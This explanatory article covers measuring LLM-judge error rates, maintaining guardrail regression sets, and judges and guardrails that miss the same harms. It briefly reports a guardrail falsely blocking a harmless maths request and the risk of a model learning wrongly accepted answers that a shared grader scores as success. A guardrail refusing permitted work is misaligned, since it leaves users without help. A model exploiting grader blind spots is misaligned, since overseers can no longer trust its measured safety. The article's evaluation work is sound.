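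Changing the language model can cause the same problem as changing the judge, because a judge may grade one model's answers less accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with two judges on exam questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It summarizes a judge's accuracy as *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

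In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates increased the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, a method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

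The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to similar errors. In mathematics, the shared correction made Gemma look clearly worse when the two models were practically equal. Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each model and the difference in *J* between them, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or the difference is large. After a model change, anchor cases from the old model therefore aren't enough for an operator to conclude that the new model behaves better or worse. People also need to label some of the new model's answers first.

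The evidence for a judge's error rates can be thin, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers. The study applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, which a model had sorted into similar and dissimilar. The specificity of 96.8% comes from 91 correct verdicts out of 94, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. None of the labelled pairs had both items from human reviewers, and the study describes applying the same error rates to such pairs as an untested assumption.

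### Maintaining the regression set

*Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, by Mola, Guo and Potts, describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tests AI Guard, a guardrail for its AI agents. The test set combines simulated attacks with anonymized activity from Datadog's own agents, and labels each conversation safe or unsafe. Whenever a developer changes a rule, classifier or prompt, the system records a new version and runs it on the test set. The developer's merge request then links to the differences from the previous version, so reviewers can open the individual cases that got worse.

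In one case, AI Guard blocked a request for help with mathematics because it misclassified a block of Python code in the answer as a code injection attempt. Engineers adjusted the classifier's weighting, which Mola and colleagues say fixed the error without reducing recall. The team adds anomalies found by monitoring in production to the test set.

This is a clear account of a working routine, but it also advertises the monitoring product that Datadog used, and it doesn't give error rates, the size of the test set, or any mention of held-out cases. If engineers adjust a classifier until it passes a case in the test set, the pass shows only that they fixed that case. To find out whether they fixed the underlying problem, they would have to test the classifier on other answers that contain code.

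Held-out cases should therefore differ from the tuning cases in substance. If an operator finds forty false refusals about one school chemistry topic and puts thirty in the training data and ten in the held-out set, the classifier will probably pass those ten even if it has learned only that topic. Putting all forty in the same set avoids this. A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose twenty versions of a classifier are each right 90% of the time, and the operator tests them all on the same 300 held-out cases. The best of them will score about 93% by luck, so the operator needs new cases to measure the version it chooses.

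A test set built from past errors can show whether old mistakes have returned, but it becomes too easy and less like current traffic as users and attackers change their behavior. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.5 Instant card that it introduced its production-based tests because models were already scoring close to the maximum on many older ones. Even the new emotional-reliance test left little room for improvement from the start, since the October 2025 model scored 97.6% on it. Among the reasoning models, the live rate of emotional-reliance failures later rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the increase came from kinds of conversation that had not caused failures before, a set of old failures would not have revealed it.

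An operator can keep the regression set for its original purpose and measure current error rates on a fresh random sample of traffic. Each case in that set needs a date and a policy version so that the operator can tell which cases a rule change affects. The set needs false refusals as well as leaks. Anthropic says it verified that its narrower biology classifier still triggered on harmful content. An operator can make such a check repeatable by storing those harmful requests with the harmless ones the update was meant to allow.

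### When the judge and the guardrail miss the same things

All of these checks depend on someone being able to see the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes may go unnoticed if the judge and the guardrail come from the same language model, learned from the same labels or follow the same policy prompt. For example, if the policy omits some kind of fraud, both will let it through.

Suppose a guardrail lets through 100 harmful exchanges, and 60 of them are of a kind that the judge also labels harmless. The judge finds 90% of the other 40, or 36. If the operator collected its harmful anchor cases from exchanges that either system had flagged, the anchors include none of that kind. The operator would then estimate the judge's sensitivity at 90% and the number of leaks at 40 instead of 100. If the operator retrains the guardrail and it stops 30 of the other 40, measured leakage falls by 75%, although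 real leakage falls by only 30%.

OpenAI's measurements carry some of this risk. In the October 2025 update, OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it, so if a taxonomy wrongly listed a kind of answer as acceptable, the model could learn to give it and the grader would count it as a success. The clinicians, who provide a partly independent check, found smaller improvements than the automated graders did, but their comparison used a different baseline, so it is unclear whether shared errors explain the difference. In the later forecasting study, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade other models in the GPT-5 series. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards and warn that these graders may be imperfect.

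A judge from another developer, with separately written instructions, is less likely to repeat the guardrail's mistakes, though it may still share some because many language models learn from similar text. The anchor cases matter more than the choice of judge. They should include harmful items that neither system selected, found through red-teaming, user reports and human review of random traffic that both systems passed. If the judge catches 90% of the anchors from flagged items but only 40% of those from red-teaming, 90% is the wrong sensitivity to use in the correction.
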